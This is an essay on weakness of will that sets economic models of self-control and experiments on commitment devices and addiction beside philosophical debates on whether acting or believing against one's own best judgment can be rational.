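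In the morning, Sam values the evening by the average *u* of what he will do, which is 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the same value. Sam would therefore rank the menus the same way whether he expected to resist every night with some discomfort or to give in on two nights out of three. We could tell which he expected only by watching what he does in the evening. This result depends on leaving the effort of the contest out of Sam's morning calculation. Bénabou and Pycia leave it out because they assume that in the morning he cares only about whether he will drink.

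On their interpretation, Sam's planner wants him to abstain but loses to the doer. This keeps the conflict that the other two-self models remove, but it makes Sam look less free. If he is the planner, the doer has overpowered him, and his drinking seems closer to compulsion. If he is both, we need to explain how the planner's judgment and the doer's action are both his. Davidson avoided part of this problem by refusing to treat the divisions of the mind as agents that make their own decisions.

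### Choosing by two criteria

The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed in 2007 that people may choose by applying two criteria in a fixed order. In their model, a person first discards any option that another available option beats by the first criterion, then chooses the best of what remains by the second.

Suppose Sam's first criterion is craving. The smell of wine makes him discard abstaining, but craving doesn't decide between any other two drinks or options. His second criterion is his judgment, which ranks abstaining above beer and beer above wine. He then chooses as follows:

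| Available options | Left after craving | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain, wine | Wine | Wine |
| Abstain, beer | Abstain, beer | Abstain |
| Beer, wine | Beer, wine | Beer |
| Abstain, beer, wine | Beer, wine | Beer |

In the first row, Sam drinks wine although he judges abstaining to be better. If he still holds this judgment and still believes he could abstain, he is incontinent by Davidson's definition. Craving removes abstaining from his options before his judgment has any effect, so he does not choose the wine as the best overall tradeoff between the two.

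Sam's choices also form a cycle. He chooses wine over abstaining, abstaining over beer, and beer over wine, so no single ranking fits his choices. If we assume that he chooses in two steps, we can identify where craving interfered. He abstains when the only alternative is beer but chooses beer when wine is also available, so the availability of wine must have eliminated abstaining at the first step.

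The visitor who stays for tea but goes home when the host also offers cocaine shows the same pattern without being weak-willed. We need to observe another choice to tell the cases apart. Under Manzini and Mariotti's procedure, the visitor would take cocaine if the only other option were tea, just as Sam takes wine if the only other option is to abstain. A visitor who left because the offer revealed something about the host presumably would not take the cocaine.

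Sandroni, in *Akrasia, instincts and revealed preferences* (2011), also extends the standard theory to allow one form of incontinent choice, and identifies which observable choices would reveal it. He concludes that evidence can support claims about incontinence. However, an observer needs to assume more than a two-step procedure to call Sam's choices incontinent. A diner might first rule out meat on principle whenever a vegetarian dish is available, and then choose whatever tastes best. Her choices could follow the same pattern as Sam's, although she first applies the criterion she thinks more important.

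### Choosing at random

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose better options more often, but not always. Each option *x* has a positive weight *w*(*x*), and the probability of choosing it from a set *A* is its share of the total:

P(x from A) = w(x) / the sum of w(y) for every *y* in *A*

Suppose abstaining has a weight of 3, having one more glass 2, and finishing the bottle 1. In Luce's theory, we should expect Sam to abstain on 15 of 30 similar evenings, have one more glass on 10, and finish the bottle on 5. If finishing the bottle is not an option, we should expect him to abstain on 18 evenings and have one more glass on 12. The ratio of abstaining to having one more glass is still 3 to 2, because in this theory other options never change it.

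This assumption fails when options are near duplicates. Suppose someone puts a second, identical bottle on the table, and a glass from it also has a weight of 2. Sam's chance of abstaining then falls from 3/5 to 3/7, although the second bottle offers him nothing new.

If the weights follow Sam's judgment, he often chooses something he judges worse, and we can calculate how often. But his judgment might also vary from one evening to the next. Luce's probabilities can arise when the value a person gives each option varies by a suitable random amount and the person always chooses the option they value most at the time, so they never act against their current ranking. The same frequencies could also come from unintentional slips, such as reaching for the wrong glass.

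Luce's theory also does not single out temptation. If Sam gave pouring a glass of wine down the sink the same weight as drinking it, he would do each equally often. But people who act against their judgment usually do something that attracts them. We could give drinking a higher weight to reflect this, but the weights would then describe how strongly Sam is inclined to do each thing rather than how good he thinks it is.

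### Is incontinence represented or redescribed?

In most of these models, people still choose the option with the highest value on some scale. The present-biased student maximizes her current utility, Gul and Pesendorfer's Sam maximizes *u* + *v*, and Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self maximizes benefits minus the cost of control. Ostapiuk objects that most economic models of self-control keep the standard assumption that people do what is best for them. If so, these models explain the behavior of incontinent people by treating them as if they were not incontinent.

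We can test the objection on Gul and Pesendorfer's numbers by supposing that drinking has *v* = 4. Once the wine is on the table, drinking is worth 2 to Sam and abstaining is worth 5 − 4 = 1, because he has to resist. If *v* measures how unpleasant resisting would be, he should take it into account. Drinking is then better all things considered, so he is right to drink, and he regrets only that the wine is there.

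Bratman's Sam might reply that he has already counted the discomfort of resisting and still thinks it would be better to abstain. We could then treat *u* as his judgment, with the discomfort included, and *u* + *v* as the strength of his desires. He would judge abstaining better than drinking, by 5 to 2, but his desire to drink would be stronger, by 6 to 5, which is how Mele describes incontinence. In the morning he would still rank an evening when wine is available equal to one when he has to drink, because he knows he will give in. His ranking of menus and his choice to drink are therefore the same on both interpretations, so the objection is right that the model does not represent incontinence as such.

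Gul and Pesendorfer do not think economists need to represent choice against one's own best judgment. In 2002 they discussed psychologists' claim that people often knowingly act against their own interest. For economists who use revealed preference, this claim has no clear meaning unless it shows up in choices. Gul and Pesendorfer think choices among menus provide that evidence, because what people choose before they face a temptation reveals what they think of it. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) extended the argument. According to the blog Noahpinion (2015), they accept that psychology can suggest ideas for economic models, but reject its use to test those models or to decide what makes people better off.

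This approach is a reasonable way to study who will buy a pension that locks their money away, but it is less helpful in deciding which choices should count when people disagree with their earlier selves. O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run utility can imply that a cigarette tax would make a smoker better off even if she would vote against it whenever she could. Gul and Pesendorfer think her own choices should be able to refute a claim about her welfare.

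The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that we can always settle such conflicts by comparing utility. Ostapiuk retells Schelling's example from a film of *Moby-Dick*, in which the crew hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop and is later glad to be alive. Schelling points out that Ahab is no longer in pain when he is grateful, so his gratitude does not prove that the pain was worth it. Ostapiuk proposes that we should side with a person's intentions, in Holton's sense, against the desires of the moment. That would support a smoker's resolution to quit, but Sam may never have resolved to stop drinking. To find out whether he thinks the wine is worth it, we would have to ask him while he drinks, and Gul and Pesendorfer's method does not use such answers.

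## Whether people's judgments change before they give in

The main theories of incontinence differ on what Sam would sincerely answer if asked which option is better. The table compares the predicted answers at three times, assuming he could have abstained.

| | At noon | While he drinks | The next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| His judgment changes (Socrates, Levy) | Abstaining | Drinking | Abstaining |
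| His judgment stays the same, but his wants outgrow it (Mele) | Abstaining | Abstaining | Abstaining |
| He fails to draw the conclusion his reasons support (Davidson) | Abstaining | Abstaining in the light of his reasons, but drinking outright | Abstaining |
| People do what they sincerely judge best (Hare) | Abstaining | Drinking, even if he tells his friend otherwise | Abstaining |

The views differ only in the middle column, so Sam's plans at noon and his regrets in the morning don't help us choose between them. Most of the evidence about temptation concerns plans and regrets like these.

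In 2009 Holton called the change in the first row "judgment shift" and argued that temptation normally produces it. Earlier, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he had described three ways desire can defeat a resolution. It can overwhelm a person's judgment, corrupt the judgment so that giving in seems best, or move the person so fast that they never form a judgment. Only people whose judgment is overwhelmed are clearly incontinent.

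### Children who give up waiting

Some evidence for judgment shift comes from experiments that the psychologists Karniol and Miller published in 1983. They let 158 third-graders take a less attractive reward immediately or wait for one they preferred. After waiting ten minutes with the preferred reward in front of them, children valued it less than they had at the start, but only if they had originally valued the two rewards almost equally. In a further study, children gave up waiting soonest under the conditions that had reduced ratings most.

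Holton uses these results to explain why dwelling on the benefits of holding out can be a mistake. A tempted person judges those benefits less valuable, so thinking about them may weaken the resolution. He also notes that when the reward for waiting is much larger, thinking about it seems to help. This exception matters for people like Newman, the dieter who ate the donuts, because he was choosing between a snack and avoiding a serious risk of death, and he can hardly have thought the two nearly equal.

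Even for closely matched rewards, the results don't establish that children gave up because their judgment had changed. If two rewards are almost equally good, there is little reason to wait for the better one, so we would expect short waits anyway. A child could also like the toy less than before and still think it worth waiting another five minutes for, since judging a toy is different from judging what to do.

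Some changes of mind during a wait are sensible. The philosopher Nora Heinzelmann, writing on the Brains Blog, points out that simple discounting cannot explain why a child starts waiting for a second marshmallow and then gives up, because the second marshmallow should become more attractive as it gets closer. More complicated models also account for uncertainty. A child who expected the adult back in two minutes, and has now waited ten, has learned something about how long the wait may be. The child's judgment can therefore change without being corrupted by temptation.

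An experiment with younger children suggests that reflection and temptation may favor different choices. In *The Effect of Cognitive Restructuring on Delay of Gratification*, Nisan and Koriat (1984) asked kindergarten children to choose between a small reward now and a large one later. They then told each child about another child who had chosen the opposite, and asked for reasons that would justify that choice. Thinking of reasons changed children's later choices only when the reasons were for waiting. Perhaps the children who first chose the small reward already half accepted that waiting was better and needed only to think about it, but they may equally have had no opinion until someone asked them.

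If temptation does change judgments, it is also harder to see how resolutions protect us. Holton thinks a resolution combines an intention with a second intention not to let temptation weaken the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine this second intention just as easily. Someone who has come to think that one cigarette would be fine can also come to think that this is a good time to reconsider the resolution.

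### People who restrict their own choices

Economists have collected much more evidence about people who pay to limit what they can do later. In one experiment, reported in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who said they averaged three to nine standard drinks a day. The drivers visited an office every evening for three weeks and took a breath test.

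Some of the men could choose how Schilbach would pay them for the following week. One option paid 60 rupees for each visit if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober. About half preferred this to a flat 120 rupees, although it could never pay them more. About a third preferred it even to a flat 150 rupees, giving up at least 30 rupees a visit, or a tenth of a typical day's income.

Offering men the scheme raised the share who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or a third. But they drank almost as much overall, because they mostly put off drinking until later in the day. Their savings at the office rose by more than half, with no clear change in their earnings.

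Commitment devices can also help people save. Schilbach cites a 2006 study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin of a commitment savings account in the Philippines as evidence that such devices work in at least some cases. In Chennai he gave half the men, chosen at random, an account from which they could not withdraw money until the study ended. The account and the sobriety scheme each led men to save more, but having both was no better than having one. Schilbach takes this to suggest that alcohol itself causes problems of self-control, perhaps by making people care less about the future while they are drunk. If so, drinkers may hold their original judgment when they start drinking and lose it as they drink more, and Sam, who has already had plenty of wine, is not the best test of whether a judgment can survive temptation.

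Few people in other studies have been willing to pay much for commitment. In one experiment that Schilbach describes, more than half the participants restricted their future choices when doing so was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied a more ordinary temptation, smartphones, in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override the limits on the spot. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept using them to the end. Over twelve weeks, having the option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing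 to give up $4.20 to keep the option for three weeks.

People sometimes accept commitments because they are confused or want to please the experimenters. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept choosing limits for twelve weeks, and that those who used the limits more also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut down. In a separate part of the experiment, participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. When they compared this offer with a fixed payment, 24% said they valued it more because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

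Using an economic model, they estimated that people would spend 31% less time on these apps if they had no self-control problems. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn that the data come from 2020, before short videos became so common, and that participants had help choosing limits that matched their own ideal use.

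### What a wish for commitment reveals

Suppose three of Schilbach's drivers choose the sobriety scheme on Monday, knowing that it will cost them money, and all three drink on Friday afternoon. By then, the first has decided that he deserves a drink after a hard week. The second thinks, as he orders, that he is making a mistake. The third could not have refused. All three make the same choices on both days, but only the second is incontinent.

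When people pay to commit themselves in advance, this suggests that they expect either to give in to a temptation or to find resisting it unpleasant. It does not show what people will judge best at the moment they give in.

The smartphone data have another possible explanation. Many participants reported using their phones longer than they intended, and both the limits and the payments reduced how often they reported mindless use. Someone who scrolls for an hour without thinking about the time may be acting neither against their judgment nor on a changed one. A time limit would help them just by interrupting the scrolling.

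Toussaert came closer to measuring conflict at a single moment, in an experiment with 120 people at New York University. Participants watched a number that changed every second and were asked five times to report it, earning $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read another participant's strange personal story during the task would be paid for only four of the five reports. Before starting, participants ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, having the choice to read it, and getting the story for certain.

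Of the 120 people, 43 (36%) ranked no access to the story first and the choice second, as people do if they expect to resist but find resisting unpleasant. The share fell to 23% when the test also required them to be willing to pay for these preferences. Only 2.5% ranked the arrangements like someone who wants to avoid the story and is sure to give in.

A random draw decided each person's arrangement, so some people who wanted no access to the story could still choose to read it. Among people who had that choice, only one of those whose rankings suggested that they expected to resist read the story, compared with more than 20% of the others. These results suggest that people can feel tempted without changing their minds. But they provide almost no evidence about the judgments of people who give in, because hardly anyone who had wanted to avoid the story read it.

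### Asking people while they are tempted

Sam is drinking when he tells his friend what he thinks, which is closer to the evidence we need. Hare would suspect him of repeating what sensible people say. Heinzelmann has a similar doubt about a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she would really prefer a good night's sleep. According to discounting theory, either she is not ordering wholeheartedly or she does not mean what she says. But as Heinzelmann's post explains, the theory assumes that people choose what they prefer. It would have to reject her statement whatever she was thinking.

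Levy gives a psychological reason for doubt. He thinks people have only patchy access to their own minds and often discover their judgments by noticing what they are inclined to say. In his example, Nessa watches Netflix instead of writing a paper she has promised. She may say she ought to be working because prudence or morality recommends it, and mistake this for her judgment about what is best overall. We could partly check for this error by asking Nessa whether she would still say she ought to be working after considering how much she is enjoying the show and how tired she is.

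Two other contributors to the roundtable explain how a judgment could stay the same without controlling what someone does. Julia Haas distinguishes a deliberative system, which works out the consequences of each option, from a habitual system and a hardwired one. On her account, the system likely to be most accurate in a given kind of situation takes control, even if another system favors a better option. Davidson's man brushes his teeth because habit is usually reliable at bedtime, although he knows tonight is different. Chandra Sripada suggests that people decide whether to exert self-control by unconsciously weighing advantages and disadvantages, and that the result can differ from their conscious judgment.

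Zina Ward objects that accounts like Haas's count too many actions as weakness of will. Someone who means to drive to a party but absent-mindedly drives to work is also acting on habit instead of deliberation, but isn't being weak-willed. Ward also doubts that the mind divides neatly into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, as many such theories assume. Even if Haas or Sripada is right about the mechanism, that shows only that people's judgments could persist when they give in. We would still need evidence that they do.

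### Is addiction a form of incontinence?

Addiction may be evidence that people sometimes act against a judgment they still hold. The psychologist Nick Heather has argued that addiction is a form of incontinence, while Henden has argued that it is not. To settle this, we need to know whether people with addictions still judge it better to abstain when they use drugs, and whether they are free to abstain.

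Levy doubts that people with addictions still judge that they shouldn't use when they give in. His account starts from cells in the midbrain that release dopamine when a reward is better than expected. Once an animal learns that a signal predicts the reward, the cells respond to the signal instead. Addictive drugs increase dopamine directly, so the brain never adjusts to them and its response to the signals keeps growing. When someone trying to quit sees a sign that the drug is available, the brain registers a situation much better than it predicted. One way to remove this mismatch is to change the judgment from "I shouldn't use" to "I shouldn't, except after a day like this".

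Levy suggests that something weaker happens in ordinary temptation, but he calls this "doubly speculative" because the evidence does not establish even his account of addiction. He recommends keeping signals of reward out of sight. This is good advice, but it doesn't test his theory, because Mele's theory predicts the same benefit.

In the Chennai experiment, an extra 60 rupees persuaded some very heavy drinkers to stay sober until the evening, so their daytime drinking was not completely beyond their control. However, Schilbach had excluded men with certain medical conditions or a history of withdrawal problems, who might have found it hardest to abstain.

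The psychologist Agnes Moors argues that drug use is usually directed at a goal. If it were a pure habit, people would keep using the drug even when they no longer valued the result. In animals, researchers have found habitual drug-seeking only under narrow conditions, and Moors reports that five recent attempts to produce habits experimentally in humans failed. She thinks many smokers are trying to relieve stress and reasonably expect that smoking a cigarette is more likely to do this than skipping one is to protect their health.

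This makes smoking look more like a choice, but not necessarily an incontinent one. A smoker who thinks relief tonight is worth the small added risk is doing what seems best, while another may smoke for the same relief and still judge that it isn't worth the risk. Evidence that behavior has a goal, or responds to money, can help rule out compulsion, but we can't use it to tell these smokers apart.

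### Measuring a judgment as someone gives in

To tell them apart, researchers would need to record people's judgments immediately before they give in, as well as earlier in the day. When someone reaches a time limit they set that morning, a phone app could offer them ten more minutes. It could also ask whether it would be better to stop, taking everything into account, including how much they are enjoying themselves, and how strongly they want to continue.

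The app would have to ask people before they choose, since those who have already continued may invent a justification. If judgments usually shift, most people who then continue will have said that continuing is better, although they thought otherwise that morning. If Mele is right, many will have said that stopping is better but that they want more strongly to continue.

The question might also change what people choose, as asking for reasons did in Nisan and Koriat's experiment. The app should therefore ask only on randomly selected occasions, so that researchers can compare how often people stop when it asks and when it doesn't. If people stop much more often when it asks, they were probably not thinking about their judgment beforehand, which would support Aristotle's idea that people can know what is best without using that knowledge.

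Insincere answers are harder to deal with. One partial check would be to let participants decide whether the app should cut off a stranger with the same limit and habits. Someone who would stop the stranger but keeps scrolling is doing more than repeating a conventional opinion. Hare could still deny that this person judges it better to stop, because he holds that sincere assent requires acting on the judgment oneself. He could say the same of anyone who was able to stop but continued, whatever they answered, so the experiment could test the other theories but not his.

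## Whether acting against one's judgment can be rational

Even if an experiment like this found that many people keep scrolling while judging it better to stop, we would still have to decide whether they are irrational. Davidson thought that people who act against their best judgment are always irrational, because they break his principle of continence. Later philosophers have stated a similar rule more carefully, and others have argued that breaking it is sometimes rational.

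### The enkratic requirement

John Broome calls the rule *enkrasia*, from the Greek for self-command. Roughly, as Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, puts it, rationality requires people to intend whatever they believe they ought to do. An exact statement has to be longer, and Broome (2013), in *Enkrasia*, explains why. The version in his book *Rationality Through Reasoning* amounts to this:

- Rationality requires of a person that, if she believes at some time that she herself ought to do something, and believes that it is then up to her whether she does it, she intends at that time to do it.

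The extra conditions exclude people who are not in conflict with themselves. A guest may believe that whoever spilled the wine ought to clean it up, without realizing that she spilled it. Someone else may believe he ought to be asleep by midnight, but know that intending to fall asleep won't help.

Davidson's rule links what people judge better to what they do, while Broome's links what they believe they ought to do to what they intend. Broome chooses intentions because he thinks people's rationality depends only on their minds. Suppose you ought to insure your house, so you fill in the form and pay the premium, but a clause you haven't read excludes houses with cedar roofs, like yours. You have failed to insure the house, but you are no less rational than a neighbor with a tiled roof who took the same steps.

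We can read the rule in two ways, depending on how much of it "rationality requires" covers. Assume that Sam believes he ought to abstain:

- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that *if Sam believes he ought to abstain, he intends to abstain*.
- **Narrow scope:** if Sam believes he ought to abstain, rationality requires that *he intends to abstain*.

Broome's wide-scope rule forbids Sam from believing that he ought to abstain while not deciding to abstain. He can comply by deciding to abstain or by ceasing to believe that he ought to. Under the narrow-scope rule, as long as he has the belief, he can comply only by deciding to abstain.

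The difference matters most when the belief is bad. If a man believes he ought to burn down his neighbor's house, the narrow-scope rule rationally requires him to intend to do it. The wide-scope rule requires only that he either intend to do it or give up the belief. But the wide-scope rule also has an awkward consequence, because the ice-cream eater who persuades herself that she deserves a second helping complies with it as fully as someone who puts down the spoon. Broome can reply that enkrasia is only one of many requirements of rationality, and that she presumably violates another by believing what she wants to believe.

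### Acting against a mistaken judgment

Robert Audi (1990), Alison McIntyre (1990) and Nomy Arpaly (2000) questioned whether incontinence is always irrational. They start from the fact that a "better judgment" is only a judgment about which option is better, and it can be wrong or badly supported. McIntyre points out that incontinent people may be doing what they have most reason to do, even though they don't believe they are.

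McIntyre's example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery but thinks he ought to turn him in, because he regards Jim as Miss Watson's property. When he has the chance, he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Huck ignored his affection for Jim and other highly relevant considerations, so his judgment was not really an all-things-considered one.

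Tenenbaum doubts that Huck is incontinent. Huck did the right thing for the right reasons, which may be better evidence of what he judged best than anything he says to himself about property. Even though Huck is fictional, Tenenbaum is not sure we can coherently stipulate that he judged it better, all things considered, to turn Jim in.

Arpaly's example is harder to redescribe. Emily has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. As the program goes on, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should continue. In fact, her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and she is very unlike the students who are thriving. One day she quits on impulse because of how she feels, still believing that she ought to stay.

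Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally. Quitting conflicts with one of Emily's beliefs but fits many of her other beliefs and desires, and Arpaly sees no reason to give that one belief special authority: "An agent's best judgment is just another belief." Arpaly agrees with Davidson that Emily may be baffled by her own action, but thinks it may still have been rational.

This claim is about how to assess people. Arpaly does not advise anyone to act against their best judgment. *acting rationally* (2019), an online commentary on Arpaly's paper, explains why such advice would be hard to follow. Someone who decides that it is most rational to see a movie instead of working on a paper has changed their judgment, so seeing the movie no longer goes against it. Someone who does go against their judgment can only realize afterward, such as the next day, that going to the movie made more sense than they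 had thought.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that even if Emily had most reason to quit, her thinking was at fault, because she weighed her reasons, concluded that she shouldn't quit, and quit anyway. The fault is in her procedure, as when someone gets the right answer to a sum by making two mistakes that cancel out.

Arpaly may not need to deny this. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her later book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, on cases in which someone would be "significantly irrational" if she followed her best judgment but "only trivially so" if she acted against it. Someone who acts against her judgment in such a case is still slightly irrational. If the same is true of Emily, Arpaly and the traditional view disagree mainly about how much that irrationality matters.

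The narrow-scope rule requires Emily to intend to stay for as long as she believes she ought to, so she violates it by quitting. The wide-scope rule requires only that her belief and her intention agree. She would have done best to conclude that she should leave, and then to leave. Since she didn't reach that conclusion, staying would have meant acting on a badly supported judgment, while leaving put her intention in conflict with her belief. A defender of the wide-scope rule can agree with Arpaly that staying would have been worse.

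Emily's case depends on her having other attitudes that favor quitting. Broome describes someone who ought to turn left but firmly believes, on strong but misleading evidence, that he ought to turn right. If he has no attitudes that favor turning left, nobody would call it rational for him to do so. Broome notes that this case differs from Huck's, because Huck's decision fits attitudes he already has. Thoma's buyer judges the second boat better but finds every relevant feature of the first more desirable. Her case is closer to Emily's, since the buyer's own attitudes support the option she judges worse.

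### Believing what the evidence seems not to support

A similar dispute concerns belief. Sophie Horowitz describes people who believe something while also believing that their evidence doesn't support it. Some philosophers doubt that this is possible. Jonathan Adler argues that a desire can keep its strength after we decide not to act on it, but that we cannot keep a belief once we find the evidence against it decisive. Others accept that it happens but disagree about whether it can be rational.

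Going against one's own judgment is clearly irrational in many cases. Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, describes Anya, a doctor who has calculated a drug dosage for a patient. She then learns that she has been awake for 30 hours, and she knows that she often miscalculates when tired. If she stays confident in the dosage while admitting that her confidence is probably irrational, she is making a serious mistake, even if her calculation is correct.

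Christensen thinks that Berto, a philosophy student, is different. Berto has volunteered to test a drug that makes people misjudge certain logical arguments. People who take it feel clear-headed, but they nearly always think that valid arguments are invalid and that invalid ones are valid. Berto has seen videos of himself on the drug, confidently giving wrong answers. Today the experimenters give him a placebo without telling him, and show him an argument that is in fact valid. He reasons as follows:

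1. The argument looks valid to him.
2. He believes that he is on the drug, so he concludes that the argument is probably invalid. If half of the test arguments are valid and people on the drug get nine in ten wrong, he should be 90% confident of this.
3. According to the theory of rationality he has learned, a perfectly rational person in his position would first assess the argument correctly and then allow for the drug. Faced with an *invalid* argument, this person would see that it was invalid, allow for the drug, and conclude that it was valid.
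4. Berto thinks that this argument is invalid. He therefore thinks that the rational conclusion would be that it is valid, and that his own belief is irrational.

Berto is confident that the argument is invalid and that he is irrational to think so. Anya's evidence that her belief was irrational was also evidence that it was false, but Berto expects irrational beliefs about these arguments to be true, so he has no reason to give his up. If someone offered him a prize for the right answer, he would do best to consider whether the argument seemed valid to him and then give the opposite answer.

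The third step is easy to question. Perhaps rationality requires Berto only to correct for how the argument looks *to him*. It looks valid, so it would be rational for him to conclude that it is invalid, and he could see that this was rational. Christensen rejects this simpler theory because it makes Berto's assessment just another piece of evidence, so that the argument's actual validity has no bearing on what he should believe.

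Christensen's other example does not rely on the third step. Chitra's teachers, whom she reasonably regards as experts, have convinced her that only deductive reasoning makes beliefs rational. They admit that predictions from past experience are usually accurate. Chitra is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as sandwiches always have, but thinks this confidence is irrational. It would be absurd for her to start worrying about the sandwich. To call her irrational, we would have to say she should not have believed her teachers.

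Michael Titelbaum's view implies that she should not have. He argues that people always have justification for believing the truth about what rationality requires of them, and that no experience can defeat that justification. Christensen replies that even a perfect reasoner has to learn from experience whether her mind is working properly, so if she has evidence that it isn't, she cannot simply trust her own thinking about rationality.

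Horowitz argues that beliefs of the form "*p*, but my evidence doesn't support *p*" are unstable. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, which extends the dispute to AI agents that check their own reasoning, Agolli (2026) explains one worry behind this view. Anya could combine her two beliefs and conclude that her evidence must be misleading on this occasion. If that were good reasoning, people could dismiss any warning about their thinking by relying on the very conclusion it casts doubt on. Berto, by contrast, takes the warning seriously and reverses his answer because of it. Christensen credits Horowitz with first noticing that cases like Anya's differ from those in which people expect rational beliefs to be inaccurate.

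Brian Weatherson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio agree with Christensen that incontinent beliefs can be rational, but are more critical of the people who hold them. Weatherson thinks such people will say or do things that an ideal agent would not. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that they show a bad disposition. Someone who keeps a belief after mistakenly concluding that it is irrational will probably do the same when the conclusion is correct, because people can't reliably tell whether it is. Christensen answers that Berto's disposition is more selective. If Berto learned that he tends to underrate women's job applications, he would revise his view of the candidates, because nothing in his theory suggests that biased judgments are accurate.

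If Christensen is right, no general rule requires people's beliefs to match their opinions about which beliefs are rational. But this would not show that Sam is rational, because his case differs from Berto's. Berto believes what he thinks is true, and doubts only whether it is rational to believe it. A drinker in Berto's position would think that drinking was the best thing to do but somehow irrational, whereas Sam thinks that drinking is not the best thing to do.

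### How people rate their own choices

The arguments about Huck and Emily rely on philosophers' reactions to examples. In *The varying rationality of weakness of the will* (2022), Messerli, Fink and Reuter tested how other people assess weak-willed choices. They asked 505 people to imagine one of two situations. In one, a colleague brings pastries to work a few days after the participant has started a diet on a doctor's advice. In the other, the participant has to choose between writing a job application letter and watching a favorite film. Participants rated the value of each option, all things considered, from 0 to 10, said which they would choose, and then rated how rational their choice was, from −3 to 3.

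Of the 121 people who chose the pastry or the film, 54 had given the other option a higher value. Only 19 of the 384 who chose the diet or the letter had done so. People rated their choices as less rational when those choices conflicted with their own valuations. But which option they chose made a larger difference, and those who chose the pastry or the film rated themselves as less rational even when they had valued that option more.

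Some participants might have thought that they could write the letter the next day, so the researchers ran the couch scenario again with 302 new people and a deadline of midnight. The average ratings were:

| Choice | In line with the person's own valuation | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the letter | +2.43 | +0.50 |
| Watch the film | −0.50 | −1.71 |

People who wrote the letter although they valued the film more rated themselves as more rational than people who watched the film and valued it more. If acting on one's judgment were all that mattered, the film-watchers would have rated themselves as more rational. Messerli and colleagues suggest that most participants thought they *ought* to write the letter, however much they valued it. In that case, those who wrote it despite valuing the film more broke a rule like Davidson's but followed Broome's.

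They try to derive the whole ranking from three requirements, which they treat as about equally important:

- Don't intend one option while valuing another more highly.
- Intend what you judge you ought to do.
- Don't value anything more highly than what you judge you ought to do.

By their count, the four groups satisfy three, two, one and none of these, in order of rating. But this count seems mistaken, because people who watch the film despite valuing the letter more satisfy the last requirement, and people who write the letter despite valuing the film more break it. Apart from those who write the letter and value it more, each group then satisfies exactly one requirement, so the count can't explain why the other three groups' ratings differ. The ranking does follow if we drop the last requirement and treat the second, which is close to Broome's, as more important than the first.

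The study has other limits. Participants only imagined the pastry and the film, which made both less tempting, and nobody asked them what they thought they ought to do. Their answers suggest that people ordinarily see some irrationality in acting against one's own valuation. But neither scenario gave participants a reason to think their valuation was mistaken, so we cannot infer from the results what they would say about Emily.

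### Can an exploiter take advantage of incontinence?

Decision theorists often defend a requirement of rationality by showing that people who break it can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. He would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to the associate one. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, he has his original contract and $60 less.

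A similar trick doesn't work on everyone who acts against their judgment. If it did, we would have an argument for the enkratic requirement that did not depend on reactions to examples. Suppose Sam always judges it better to abstain, always drinks, and will pay up to $5 for a glass of wine. His choices fit a single ranking, in which a glass of wine counts for as much as $5. He accepts a trade only if it moves him up this ranking, and having what he started with but less money is lower down. So no series of trades he accepts can leave him with what he started with but less money.

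Suppose Sam pays a bartender $4 for a drink he thinks he would be better off without. By his own judgment, he has paid to make things worse. But someone who thought the drink was worth buying would pay the same price for it, and we would not say that the bartender had exploited them. We count Sam's purchase as a loss only because we measure it by his judgment instead of his choices, so we have already assumed that he ought to follow his judgment.

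If Sam is incontinent only some of the time, though, he can lose money. On an evening when he follows his judgment, he might pay $1 to have the bottle taken away, and later, when he acts against it, pay $1 to get it back. He would then have the same bottle and $2 less. But a person who kept changing her mind about wine, and always did what she judged best at the time, would lose $2 in the same way. For any incontinent person, we can imagine someone who makes exactly the same choices and judges each one best when she makes it. An exploiter would make the same profit from both, so the loss can't be what is wrong with incontinence in particular.

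Gustafsson thinks that a money pump shows irrationality only if its victims know in advance which offers they will face. If Sam knew that he would buy the bottle back, he could save his first dollar. *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* adds that such schemes work only on people who decide on each offer separately instead of on the whole series together. But Sam would have the same problem even if he had only one decision to make.

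Using money pumps to support the enkratic requirement raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose the professor ranks the three jobs in a circle, but ignores these judgments and keeps the contract he has. The dean gets nothing, because the professor loses $60 only if he acts on his judgments. Incontinence would therefore protect him. If preferences are judgments, the money-pump argument assumes that people act on them, so it can't be used to prove that they should. If preferences are patterns of choice, the argument doesn't need this assumption, but then it isn't about judgments.

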